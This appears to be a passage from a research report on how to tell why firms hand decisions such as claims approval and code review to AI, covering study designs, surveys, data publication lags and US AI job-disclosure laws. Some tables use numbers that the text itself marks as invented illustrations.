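Approval records and headcount can show that an insurer has handed its claims processing to AI, but not why it did so. To find the cause, a researcher has to estimate what the insurer would have done without, for example, a new AI model, an aggressive rival or an enthusiastic chief executive. That estimate requires a comparison with firms or a period that the suspected cause didn't affect.

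### Before and after a model release

The threshold account predicts a jump soon after AI improves, so the obvious test compares delegation just before and just after a supplier releases a new model. The study needs a daily or weekly measure, such as the share of claims each insurer pays without sign-off, and the date on which each insurer got access to the model. It has four steps:

1. Choose the release, the measure and the number of weeks to compare before seeing the data.
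2. Calculate how much the measure changed at insurers that got the new model.
3. Subtract the change at similar insurers that got it later.
4. Repeat the calculation for dates on which nobody released a model.

The figures in this example are invented:

| Share of claims paid without sign-off | Four weeks before | Four weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real release, insurers with immediate access | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
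| Real release, insurers with access three months later | 18% | 22% | +4 points |
| Fake release two months earlier, first group | 13% | 18% | +5 points |
| Fake release two months earlier, second group | 13% | 16% | +3 points |

Insurers with the new model gained seven points in a plain before-and-after comparison. Those without it gained four in the same weeks, a difference of three points. But the first group also pulled ahead by two points on the fake date, because its insurers were already moving faster, so only about one point can be attributed to the model. A real study should try twenty or more fake dates and count how often a three-point gap appears when nothing has happened.

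He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, show why the fourth step matters. They tried to estimate how three model releases affected the output of developers at a software company, then added a fake release in August 2025. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so almost any date would have looked like a turning point. (August 2025 was an imperfect choice, since OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and Anthropic released a minor update to its strongest model.)

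The design can also mislead because suppliers tend to change prices, products and default settings around the time of a model release. Firms may also take months to connect a new model to their own systems. A longer window would include the slower firms, but it would also include their rivals' reactions, which are a separate possible cause of the change.

### How a small gain can move several steps at once

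Delegation to AI can rise sharply without a similar jump in AI's ability. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model of chained steps. In their example, a data scientist's work consists of defining a question, finding the data, analysing it, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist does the first and last steps and asks an AI for the report. To produce it, the AI also finds and analyses the data, and nobody looks at the intermediate results.

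Because a person checks only the end of a chain of steps, a firm may give AI a middle step even if a person would be better at that step considered by itself.

Suppose that handling a claim has four steps, and that an adjuster needs five minutes for each. Checking the AI's work takes eight minutes, and if it is wrong, the AI tries again and the adjuster checks again. If the AI gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a chain of $n$ steps takes an average of $8/q^n$ minutes of checking. The adjuster does any remaining steps by hand. With these invented numbers, the adjuster's time per claim is:

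| AI's success rate per step | AI does no steps | AI does two | AI does three | AI does all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 20 minutes | 22.8 | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 22.5 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 19.9 | 16.0 | 12.2 |

At 79%, the cheapest arrangement is for the adjuster to do all four steps, but at 80% it is for the AI to do them all. An improvement of one percentage point therefore moves the whole sequence to the AI, although the previous ten points might have moved nothing.

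At that moment, the switch saves only half a minute per claim, so it would show up in a study of who does each step but not in a study of productivity. Reorganising a department also costs money, so a real insurer would probably wait until the saving was larger and then pick a convenient date. An observer might then mistake the effect of a threshold for a manager's choice.

Demirer and colleagues found two further patterns that fit the model:

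- Jobs in which the steps suited to AI are scattered through the day have fewer steps done by AI than jobs in which those steps sit together. Tutoring, for example, mixes preparation with constant back-and-forth, whereas a lecturer can prepare everything beforehand.
- Similar steps are more likely to be done by AI in occupations where AI also does the neighbouring steps.

An AI model worked out the order of the steps in each occupation, so these results depend on that order being roughly right.

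In this model, every chain of steps ends with a person checking the output. The model can explain why the middle steps of a job pass to AI all at once, but not why an insurer would stop having a person approve payments. That final approval matters most for handover, and a firm would need some further reason to remove it, such as an error rate low enough to make checking pointless.

### A rising tide of ability

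*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI's ability itself improves in jumps. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually across many tasks.

The researchers started from a US database of occupational tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save workers at least 10% of their time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 AI models. People with experience of the work then rated over 60,000 answers on a scale of 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

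Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The success rate fell by only about seven percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long.

Earlier research by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found a slope four times as steep on research and software tasks. With that slope, a success rate of 60% would drop to about 34% on tasks ten times as long. When the curve is steep, a better model makes a whole band of longer tasks feasible at once, so new capabilities arrive in waves.

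Improvement over time also appeared gradual and broad, with success rates on short and long tasks rising at a similar pace. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Failure rates were halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, the best models would reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030.

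Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information they needed and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. These conditions are closer to writing a refusal letter than to handling a claim that requires an agent to search three databases and telephone a garage. Their data also end before the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which many users regarded as a large advance for coding agents. The study is good evidence that AI improved gradually across many short writing tasks up to late 2025, but weaker evidence about agents since then.

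It also measures what AI can do, not how much firms use it. Murray's MIT Sloan article *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens warning that the success rates don't mean a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today.

The study is evidence against the version of the threshold account in which AI suddenly becomes able to run a department. It is consistent with the version in which each firm has its own threshold. For example, if the failure rate halves every two and a half years, an insurer that tolerates errors in 10% of claims will switch two and a half years before one that tolerates 5%.

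The longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases, which is also evidence against the idea that sudden gains in ability drive delegation. If smooth growth has a probability of 0.3 when sudden gains drive delegation and 0.6 otherwise, observing it should halve the odds that they do. The growth in run times doesn't help distinguish pressure from rivals from managers' choices, because users could have been extending their trust for either reason.

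### Firms that move together

Suppose eight of ten motor insurers hand approval of small claims to AI in the same spring. They might be racing one another, or they might all have got the same model in February or bought the same claims software. Even if they did influence one another, the influence would run in both directions, so we couldn't tell from their behaviour alone who was influencing whom. Economists call this the reflection problem.

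The way around it is to find rivals that adopt for reasons of their own. Say a Spanish insurance group orders all its subsidiaries to use its claims agents from January, and one of them happens to sell motor insurance in Ohio. Other insurers in Ohio suddenly face a rival run largely by AI. Insurers in Oregon, where the group does no business, don't. The study then goes as follows:

1. Collect outside decisions of this sort, and check that conditions in the local market didn't prompt them.
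2. Measure how closely each other insurer competes with the one that adopted, for instance by how many customers get quotes from both.
3. Compare the later change in unapproved claims at closely and distantly competing insurers.
4. Check the order of events. On the competitive account, an exposed insurer should lose customers or cut its prices before it hands over its claims.

This test requires adoption dates, prices and customer numbers for named firms, including those that closed. Insurers rarely publish such data, though an insurance regulator could collect them.

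The comparison fails if the Spanish group's software supplier also opens an office in Ohio and sells to everybody there, because the local insurers would then have a new tool as well as a new rival. They might also learn from the new rival that the agents work. Home insurers in Ohio can help separate learning from rivalry, because they could learn this without losing any motor customers. If they hand over claims as quickly as the motor insurers, rivalry is probably not the main cause.

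A negative result is harder to interpret, because competition causes the whole change in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model even though no firm reacts to another.

The studies of machine tools and bank overdrafts described earlier looked for rivalry in adoption data, with mixed success. For AI, much of the evidence about rivals is what firms say about them.

### What firms say about their rivals

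In DSIT's 2025 survey, 942 British businesses that used AI, planned to or were considering it gave their main reasons. Efficiency or productivity came far ahead:

| Reason for adopting or expanding AI, 2025 | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Increase efficiency or productivity | 65% |
| Improve employees' experience or support their tasks | 16% |
| Reduce costs | 12% |
| Keep up with industry trends or technology | 12% |
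| Gain a competitive advantage or keep up with competitors | 12% |

Other surveys suggest that competition plays a much larger part. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) reports that 58% of businesses using AI did so because of pressure from competitors. A Microsoft survey of 1,000 British decision-makers, cited in Nasstar's *The AI skills gap uncovered*, found that 84% of organisations were deploying AI for competitive advantage, up from 40% a year earlier.

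Competitive motives probably didn't differ that much between the businesses in these surveys, or become twice as common in a year. The wording matters a great deal, because "pressure from competitors" describes a threat, while "competitive advantage" describes an ambition. Microsoft also sells AI, so it benefits from a high figure.

The most common answer, that the firm wants to be more efficient, would be hard to interpret even if the question were perfectly worded. An insurer will give that answer whether it automates because a rival has cut premiums, because its AI has just become accurate enough, or because its new chief executive dislikes waste. The 65% figure is about equally probable under all three explanations, so its likelihood ratios are close to 1. The person answering may also not have made the decision.

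In the follow-up interviews, most businesses that had no plans to use AI still thought its adoption was inevitable. One transport business expected to use driverless lorries once somebody had built them, which is close to the threshold account. A construction company, speaking about new technology in general, said its clients were pushing it because they had bigger budgets. A study of rivals alone would miss this pressure from customers, which can lead a firm to adopt technology even when it doesn't fear its rivals.

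If the question stays the same, changes in the answers are more informative than their level. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade covered the reasons for adoption again in its 2026 round. With samples of this size, the share naming competition would need to move by about three percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation. A larger rise would be mild evidence that competition from rivals is causing the change.

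### Similar firms under different managers

The deliberate-choice account predicts that similar firms with the same AI will behave differently because different people run them. To test this, a researcher can match insurers by size, market and tools, then look for pairs in which one insurer changed its chief executive for a reason unrelated to how well AI suits the firm, such as retirement at a fixed age. If the successor is keener on AI and the insurer then hands over more claims to AI than the other insurer in the pair, the change of manager is a likely cause. The researcher needs appointment dates, approval records and enough background data to match the insurers fairly.

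A simple comparison of firms with and without keen managers would mislead. In early results from British data, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, find that firms good at setting targets are more likely to adopt AI, and that how a firm is organised matters more for adopting AI than for adopting other technologies. A well-run insurer may hand over its claims because it has tidy records and clear rules. Its managers then matter because they make the handover possible, not because they prefer it.

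Researchers also disagree about which firm characteristics matter. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger and more productive firms in four countries. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) finds that productivity does not separate users from non-users in Britain, where size matters more. Matching firms on age, size and productivity is safest, although it leaves fewer pairs to study.

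A change in a supplier's default settings can provide a cleaner comparison. For example, Claude Code's switch to auto mode in August 2026 reached the Team plan before Enterprise customers, although both had access to the same models. If approvals fell sharply on the Team plan first, neither a new capability nor a rival's move could easily explain the difference. Enterprise customers are probably larger, so the study should compare changes in approvals rather than their levels.

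Such a result would support the deliberate-choice account, with the choice made by the product maker. In a survey that same month, companies had become less willing to let agents change live systems without human review, which also suggests that the supplier was moving faster than some of its customers wanted. The result would explain when users stopped approving actions, but not why Anthropic changed the default. New capabilities or competition may explain that, since Anthropic could have acted because its automated check had become good enough or to keep customers who might otherwise have left.

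### An order to double output

Managers' choices are most visible when managers give an order. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

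The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. If people had simply responded to the order, everyone's output should have risen soon after June, but it barely changed then. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they each started using AI, then kept growing with use. The most cautious of the main estimates of the total gain from AI is 46%, though some other methods give smaller or less certain figures.

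The order may still have mattered. Most developers took up Claude Code in the wave of adoption that followed it, so the order may have raised output by causing that adoption. Everyone received the order on the same day, and He and colleagues had no similar company without such an order for comparison. They can therefore estimate what using AI did for a developer, but not how many developers would have started using it anyway.

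The study tells us more about approval. As the number of pull requests tripled, the number of reviewers grew by only half:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The share with no human review therefore rose from 11% to 32%. If most of that rise took about a year, the logistic formula used for the adoption surveys implies that the share would climb from 10% to 90% in a little over three years, which is close to a fast handover. The company had unusually favourable conditions, so other companies would probably move more slowly.

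Nobody had set a target for reducing human review. AI sped up one stage of the work so much that review, the next stage, became a bottleneck, so the company automated review too. Late in the study, it began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. Human approval can disappear this way without pressure from a rival and without anyone planning it at the start. Still, the chief technology officer chose to count pull requests, and a target for careful review might have led to a different result.

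There is also some support here for the threshold account. The share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from near zero to about 90%, most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But developers were also using AI more heavily in those months, and the fake release in August is another reason not to credit the model.

### A company that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known firm to return work from AI to people. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

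Siemiatkowski's explanation is consistent with quality having fallen because the assistant wasn't good enough or because Klarna's managers had put cost first. As with the drive-through restaurants, only a comparison with similar companies could show which. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to make both decisions look good.

Reversals like this may be unusual. In DSIT's 2025 survey, only 2% of businesses using AI expected fewer of their staff to use it in the next one or two years. This is slight evidence against the deliberate-choice account, which predicts fairly frequent reversals. It is only slight because an insurer could reinstate human approval of payments without reducing the number of staff who use AI.

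### Where two accounts still look alike

Capability thresholds and managers' choices are hardest to separate when firms tolerate different amounts of risk. If one insurer hands its claims over to AI in 2027 and a similar one does so in 2029, the dates alone don't show whether the second waited because its chief executive was more cautious or because its claims were larger and mistakes on them cost more.

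If a good new model reaches every insurer in March and all of them have handed their claims over to AI by June, either the model's new capabilities or pressure from rivals could be the cause. An insurer with a local monopoly can help distinguish the two. It should switch when the others do if capabilities are the cause, since it would save as much money, but more slowly if rivals are. Monopolies may be slow for other reasons, though, such as having little need to save money.

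Competition and managers' choices are the hardest causes to tell apart. An executive who orders staff to double their output has made a choice, but perhaps only because a rival did the same a month earlier. Asking the executive doesn't help much, for the same reasons that surveys of motives are unreliable. The test is whether a firm could have refused and survived. That takes several years of data on firms that kept people in charge, including their profits, their customers and whether they still exist. In a fast handover, most other firms would have handed their operations to AI before those data were complete.

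## Check whether the data arrive soon enough to matter

Suppose that insurers start letting AI agents pay claims without approval in January. The first figures to show it could come out in March or several years later, depending on who is counting. The delay has three parts: the interval between measurements, the publication lag, and the number of readings needed to tell a trend from noise. If the interval is $I$, the lag is $L$, and it takes $n$ new readings to be sure of a change, the longest delay is

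$$T = nI + L$$

The first new reading can come up to a full interval after a change begins, and later readings follow one interval apart. An annual survey that is published after five months and needs two new readings can therefore take up to 29 months to confirm the change. The average wait is half an interval shorter, or 23 months in this case.

### Noise mostly hides slow changes

The number of readings depends on how fast the share is moving and how noisy each reading is. With $m$ yearly rounds of a survey, the smallest steady change per year that stands out from chance is roughly

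$$\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{m(m^2-1)/12}}$$

where $s$ is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in one round. In the British government's survey, 67% of about 700 businesses using AI reported significant human checking, so $s$ is about 1.8 percentage points. Two rounds can detect a fall of about 5 points a year, three rounds a fall of 2.5 points, and four rounds a fall of 1.6.

A fast handover would probably move that share by much more than five points a year, so noise would hardly delay its detection. The interval between rounds and the publication lag would be the bigger problem. A slow handover might take four rounds to show up, but there would be time to wait for them.

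Frequent data also produce more false alarms. If each reading has a 5% chance of being a false alarm, a fortnightly survey will produce about one a year and an annual survey about one every twenty years. Waiting for two alarming readings in a row cuts the fortnightly survey's rate to about one every fifteen years, if the errors are independent. Waiting for the second reading delays a real warning by two weeks in the fortnightly survey and by a year in the annual one.

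### The delay at each source

Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, reviews the official American sources. The quickest source on jobs is a private one, the count of announced job cuts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Its total for November 2026 was out by 3 December, when Giella (2026) reported it in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

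| Source | Interval | Publication lag | Longest wait for two new readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, core AI question | 2 weeks | 18 days | 7 weeks |
| Challenger's job-cut count | 1 month | A few days | 2 months |
| Current Population Survey (US households) | 1 month | A few weeks | Under 3 months |
| Ramp's payment records | 1 month | Up to a month | 3 months |
| ADP payroll study | Monthly data, released in batches | About 2 months | 4 months, if each month came out separately |
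| Anthropic Economic Index | Recently about 3 months | 1 to 2 months for most reports | 8 months |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (US hires and departures) | 3 months | About 9 months | 15 months |
| McKinsey survey | About 1 year | 11 weeks | 2 years 3 months |
| UK government survey | 1 year | About 6 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Census AI supplement | About 2 years | 3 months | 4 years 3 months |
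| Annual Business Survey (US), AI questions | 4 years, most recently | About 2 years | 10 years |

The fastest sources count users, payments and jobs. Questions about what AI does inside a firm, or how closely people check it, appear mainly in the slow ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's supplement asked whether AI had taken over employees' tasks. The bureau finished collecting answers on 8 February 2026 and released them on 7 May. The previous round of collection had ended two years earlier.

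Data from a new official question on AI spending will arrive even more slowly. The Bureau plans to include the question in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but Goldschlag notes that only the 2023 data were available in mid-2026. At that pace, the 2025 figures won't appear before the middle of 2027.

Private sources are not guaranteed to publish at regular intervals. The Economic Index, for example, was appearing about every three months before the long gap that followed its June 2026 update.

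Quickly published employment figures can also seem more timely than they are, because employment itself reacts late. SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work*, the preliminary findings of a task force run jointly with the chipmaker Nvidia, classes employment and productivity as lagging indicators that miss early shifts in work. The insurer that stopped hiring and laid nobody off still had 90% of its staff a year later, and publishing that figure immediately would not have made it more informative.

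### One annual survey, two handovers

Suppose that AI's share of operating decisions follows a logistic curve from 5% to 95%. An annual survey measures the share perfectly, starting on the day it reaches 5%, and each result comes out five months later. The table compares a handover that takes two years with one that takes twenty:

| Months since the share was 5% | True share, two-year handover | Latest published figure | True share, twenty-year handover | Latest published figure |
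|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 | 73% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 17 | 77% | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 28 | 98% | 50% | 9% | 7% |
| 29 | 98% | 95% | 10% | 9% |

In the two-year handover, the survey's second result comes out in month 17 and shows a share of 50%, when the true figure is already 77%. The day before, the newest available figure is still 5%, so the year between surveys causes more error than the five months of processing.

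In the twenty-year handover, the same survey arrives soon enough, because the latest figure is never more than about ten points behind the true share, even in the steep middle of the curve. At the working definition's limits of three and ten years, a reported 50% would mean a true share of 69% if the climb took three years and 56% if it took ten.

A reader who trusts the curve can correct for the delay. In the two-year case, the odds rise 19-fold between the first two surveys, from 1:19 to 1:1. Five more months at the same rate multiply the odds by $19^{5/12}$, or about 3.4, which gives a share of 77%. The correction needs both surveys, so nobody could have made it before month 17.

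### Set the alarm below the level that matters

Under the alarm proposed earlier, a regulator would start audits if the ten largest motor insurers paid more than 30% of claims without approval for two quarters running. If the figures arrive a month after each quarter ends, the alarm goes off between five and a half and eight and a half months after the share passes 30%. By then the share would be 33% to 35% in the twenty-year handover, which is close enough, but 62% to 78% in the two-year handover.

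A regulator that wants to act before most claims go unapproved should therefore set the alarm at around 10%. In the fast case, the actual share would have reached 30% to 47% by the time the alarm went off. In the slow case, the alarm would go off years before there was much to worry about, but this would only lead to some early audits.

### At the pace of the past year

The formula used for the adoption surveys gave the time to climb from 10% to 90%. If the odds grow at the same rate, going from 5% to 95% takes about a third longer, because they have to grow 361-fold instead of 81-fold.

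The share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, the full climb would take about 12 years, and the share would reach 95% in late 2034. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% between McKinsey's last two surveys. At that pace, the full climb would take about ten years if the surveys were a full year apart, or closer to nine based on their actual dates.

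These series measure use rather than handover. If handover moved at this speed, the current data would be adequate. The Census figure would be about half a point out of date when published. McKinsey's would be three or four points out of date when published, and about 20 points out of date by the time the next survey replaced it.

The estimates also assume that every firm will eventually adopt AI, but the two Census readings can't show where adoption will level off. If the ceiling is only half of American firms, the same readings imply that adoption will take a little under nine years, instead of 12, to reach 95% of it.

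### When a threshold lies ahead

Extrapolation works only if whatever drove the past growth keeps driving it, and on the threshold account it doesn't. Suppose the share of claims that insurers pay without approval has risen from 2% to 2.4% in a year. The logistic curve then puts the halfway point 20 years away. But if the agents' error rate drops below the adjusters' next spring, most insurers might hand over their claims by the end of that year.

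Measuring how far insurers are from the threshold would be more useful than measuring the share more precisely. The 2.4% reflects pilots and a few unusual insurers, so it gives no information about how close the others are to switching. An insurer could test its agents and its adjusters on the same planted bad claims every month and plot the gap between their error rates. If the agents miss twice as many as the adjusters, the time until they draw level is the time their failure rate takes to halve.

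The number of firms that could switch quickly also matters. McKinsey found that a third of large organisations were experimenting with or piloting agents in 2026. These firms have already connected agents to some of their systems, so they could scale up sooner than firms that haven't started.

Neither measure gives a reliable date, because nobody knows exactly what error rate a firm will accept. Anyone who believes in thresholds should therefore rely less on forecasts and care more about how soon a jump would be detected. The Census survey would show a jump in AI use within about seven weeks, but a jump in unapproved claims could go unnoticed for years because no regular source counts them.

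### Faster data that already exist somewhere

AI suppliers could shorten the delay most easily. Anthropic has sampled conversations continuously since the spring of 2026, so the remaining delay comes from analysis and the choice to publish in batches. A supplier could post a few figures every week, such as the automation share in each product or the number of actions agents took without human approval.

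Goldschlag wants the AI laboratories to use a standard method for such figures and to sign data-sharing agreements with the statistical agencies. An agency could then match the businesses that buy AI to its records of their staff. This would fix the main fault of the logs, that the published figures don't identify firms. But the laboratories have different incentives from a government agency, and they can stop publishing whenever it no longer suits them.

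Ramp's payment records show within weeks what its customers buy, but not what the software they buy is allowed to do. Payroll records are about as quick if somebody analyses them promptly. Goldschlag thinks the government doesn't need data from payroll companies such as ADP, because its own Quarterly Workforce Indicators lag by only about three quarters and would cover far more workers. That is reasonable for a slow handover, but in a two-year handover, a nine-month lag would mean the latest figure was 50% when the true figure was 90%.

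One of his 11 proposals is better suited to the fast case. American employers must report each new hire to a state directory within 20 days, and the states pass the records to a national directory at least twice a month. If the Census Bureau linked these records to firms' answers about AI, it could see within about five weeks whether the firms using agents had stopped hiring. The bureau would also need each worker's occupation, which most states don't collect, though Washington state has begun to require it.

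Other proposals on the list would improve existing surveys:

- The Census Bureau would run its AI supplement every year, and ask about AI in every Annual Business Survey.
- The monthly survey of job openings would ask firms whether they use AI, and perhaps how many people they hired or laid off because of it.
- The monthly household survey would ask workers how they use AI.

An annual supplement with the same three-month lag would cut the longest wait for two readings from over four years to two years and three months. But in the two-year handover, the share would still have passed 95% by then.

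### Laws that make firms report

Several American laws and bills would make firms report what AI does to jobs. Most add questions to the notices employers already file before mass layoffs, called WARN notices after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act.

| Measure | Status in 2026 | What firms report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and which technology | With each notice |
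| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change | With each notice |
| California SB 951 | Signed 30 September; starts July 2027 | Layoffs substantially due to automation, by occupation and place; the job functions and type of AI involved | 60 days before the layoff |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June; unsigned in late August | Jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI; human oversight of AI | By 1 March, for the previous calendar year |
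| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Layoffs and other job effects of AI, at major companies and federal agencies | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |

California's notices arrive two months before the event, but they won't cover all job losses. According to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the law covers workplaces with at least 75 employees and defines a mass layoff as one affecting 50 or more people within 30 days. An insurer that shrinks by not replacing people who leave would never file a notice.

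An earlier version of the bill would have required a notice when a firm stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The enacted law requires only a report on AI and hiring from the state's Employment Development Department, due by 1 January 2028, which may include recommendations on such a notice. Changes in hiring appear earlier than layoffs, so the amendment removed the requirement most useful for detecting a fast handover. The department must also post a statewide summary of the layoff notices every quarter.

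The New York bill comes closest to measuring handover. Firms would have to report on subjects including human oversight of AI systems and posts they chose not to refill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The bill would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded companies operating in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

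The submissions would lag the changes they report, by more than a year in some cases, although Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as real-time data. A firm that dropped human approval in January 2027 would have until March 2028 to report it, and the state would then have to compile its annual report. A firm that missed the deadline would have 90 days to comply after the state notified it.

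The federal bill would provide data much sooner, with a delay of at most about four months. CIO Dive reported the 30-day deadline when Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner presented their draft in November 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. The summary by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) focuses on jobs, so a company whose agents took over most of its decisions without layoffs might have little to report.

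### What faster reporting costs

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Employment Development Department estimated that an earlier and broader version of the bill would cost the state $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). The department also warned that it might not be feasible to start in January 2027 because of the changes needed to its computer systems.

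These are small sums for a state of California's size, but the burden on firms is harder to estimate. A layoff notice needs a few more lines, but for New York's annual report, every covered firm would have to estimate how many people it hired, lost or never replaced because of AI. Firms that failed to file could be fined up to $500 a day.

Extra survey questions would be less of a burden. The Census survey takes a business about nine minutes, so 20,000 replies take about 3,000 hours. Another minute of questions on agents and approvals would add about 330 hours per round nationwide. But a longer form could put businesses off replying, and only 10% to 15% of them reply now.

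### Speed competes with privacy

When figures are published more often, each is based on fewer answers, and a figure based on a handful of firms can reveal what one of them said. The Census Bureau therefore withholds some results. Goldschlag reports that about 28% of the figures in the survey's state-level tables are missing for this reason. The Bureau would probably also withhold a fortnightly figure for motor insurers in Ohio.

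Another worry is that matching AI suppliers' customers to official records would show the government which firms use which AI and how much. Goldschlag would do the matching inside the statistical agencies, whose confidentiality rules already cover tax and payroll data. Those rules would protect the firms, but approvals and checks on the matched data take time. The public totals could come out quickly and the matched figures later.

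Commercial secrecy can also limit the data. Amendments to the California bill in May 2026 narrowed what firms must disclose about their AI tools. The enacted law requires firms to report the category or type of system, which will distinguish chatbots from agents only if the state puts them in separate categories.

### No boxes ticked in New York

New York's layoff form gives reason for caution about self-reporting. More than 160 companies filed notices in its first year or so, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

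If AI had contributed to layoffs at 5% of those companies and all of them had answered honestly, the chance of all 160 leaving the box unticked would have been less than 1 in 3,000. At 2%, it would have been about 4%. Either AI played almost no part in these layoffs or the companies weren't reporting it.

Announcements elsewhere suggest the second. Companies cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the cuts Challenger counted. That total covers the whole country and a mostly later period, and companies have reasons to blame AI when they talk to investors that they don't have when they fill in a government form. A firm might well give investors and the labour department different explanations for the same layoff, each partly true.

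The form also makes it easy to leave the box empty. Its wording doesn't make clear whether AI has to be the only cause or one of several, and employers may think the question is optional because New York didn't amend the underlying law. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, wants specific guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. California's law is clearer about whether employers must answer, because it makes the information part of a required notice, but it still leaves them to judge whether AI was a "substantial" cause.

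GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* raises the same doubt about whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI under the federal proposals. In National Law Review's account of the New York bill, David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that firms' answers would be inconsistent because most AI tools raise productivity rather than replace particular workers. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, adds that AI changes a lot within a single reporting year and suggests getting timelier information from AI laboratories.

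Attributing changes in a firm to AI will probably get harder. Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm has used AI, the less it can separate AI's effects from those of its other changes since then. An insurer can say what happened in the month after it switched on its AI claims agents. Five years later, after it has added products and reorganised the department, nobody there will know how many adjusters it would employ without them.

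Asking for counts instead of causes would avoid much of this, because an insurer could take the number and value of payments that no person approved from its own records. The insurer could still game the figures by keeping an approval button that somebody presses out of habit. But a regulator could compare the insurer's return with the payment records, and plant a few bad claims to see whether anyone was reading them.
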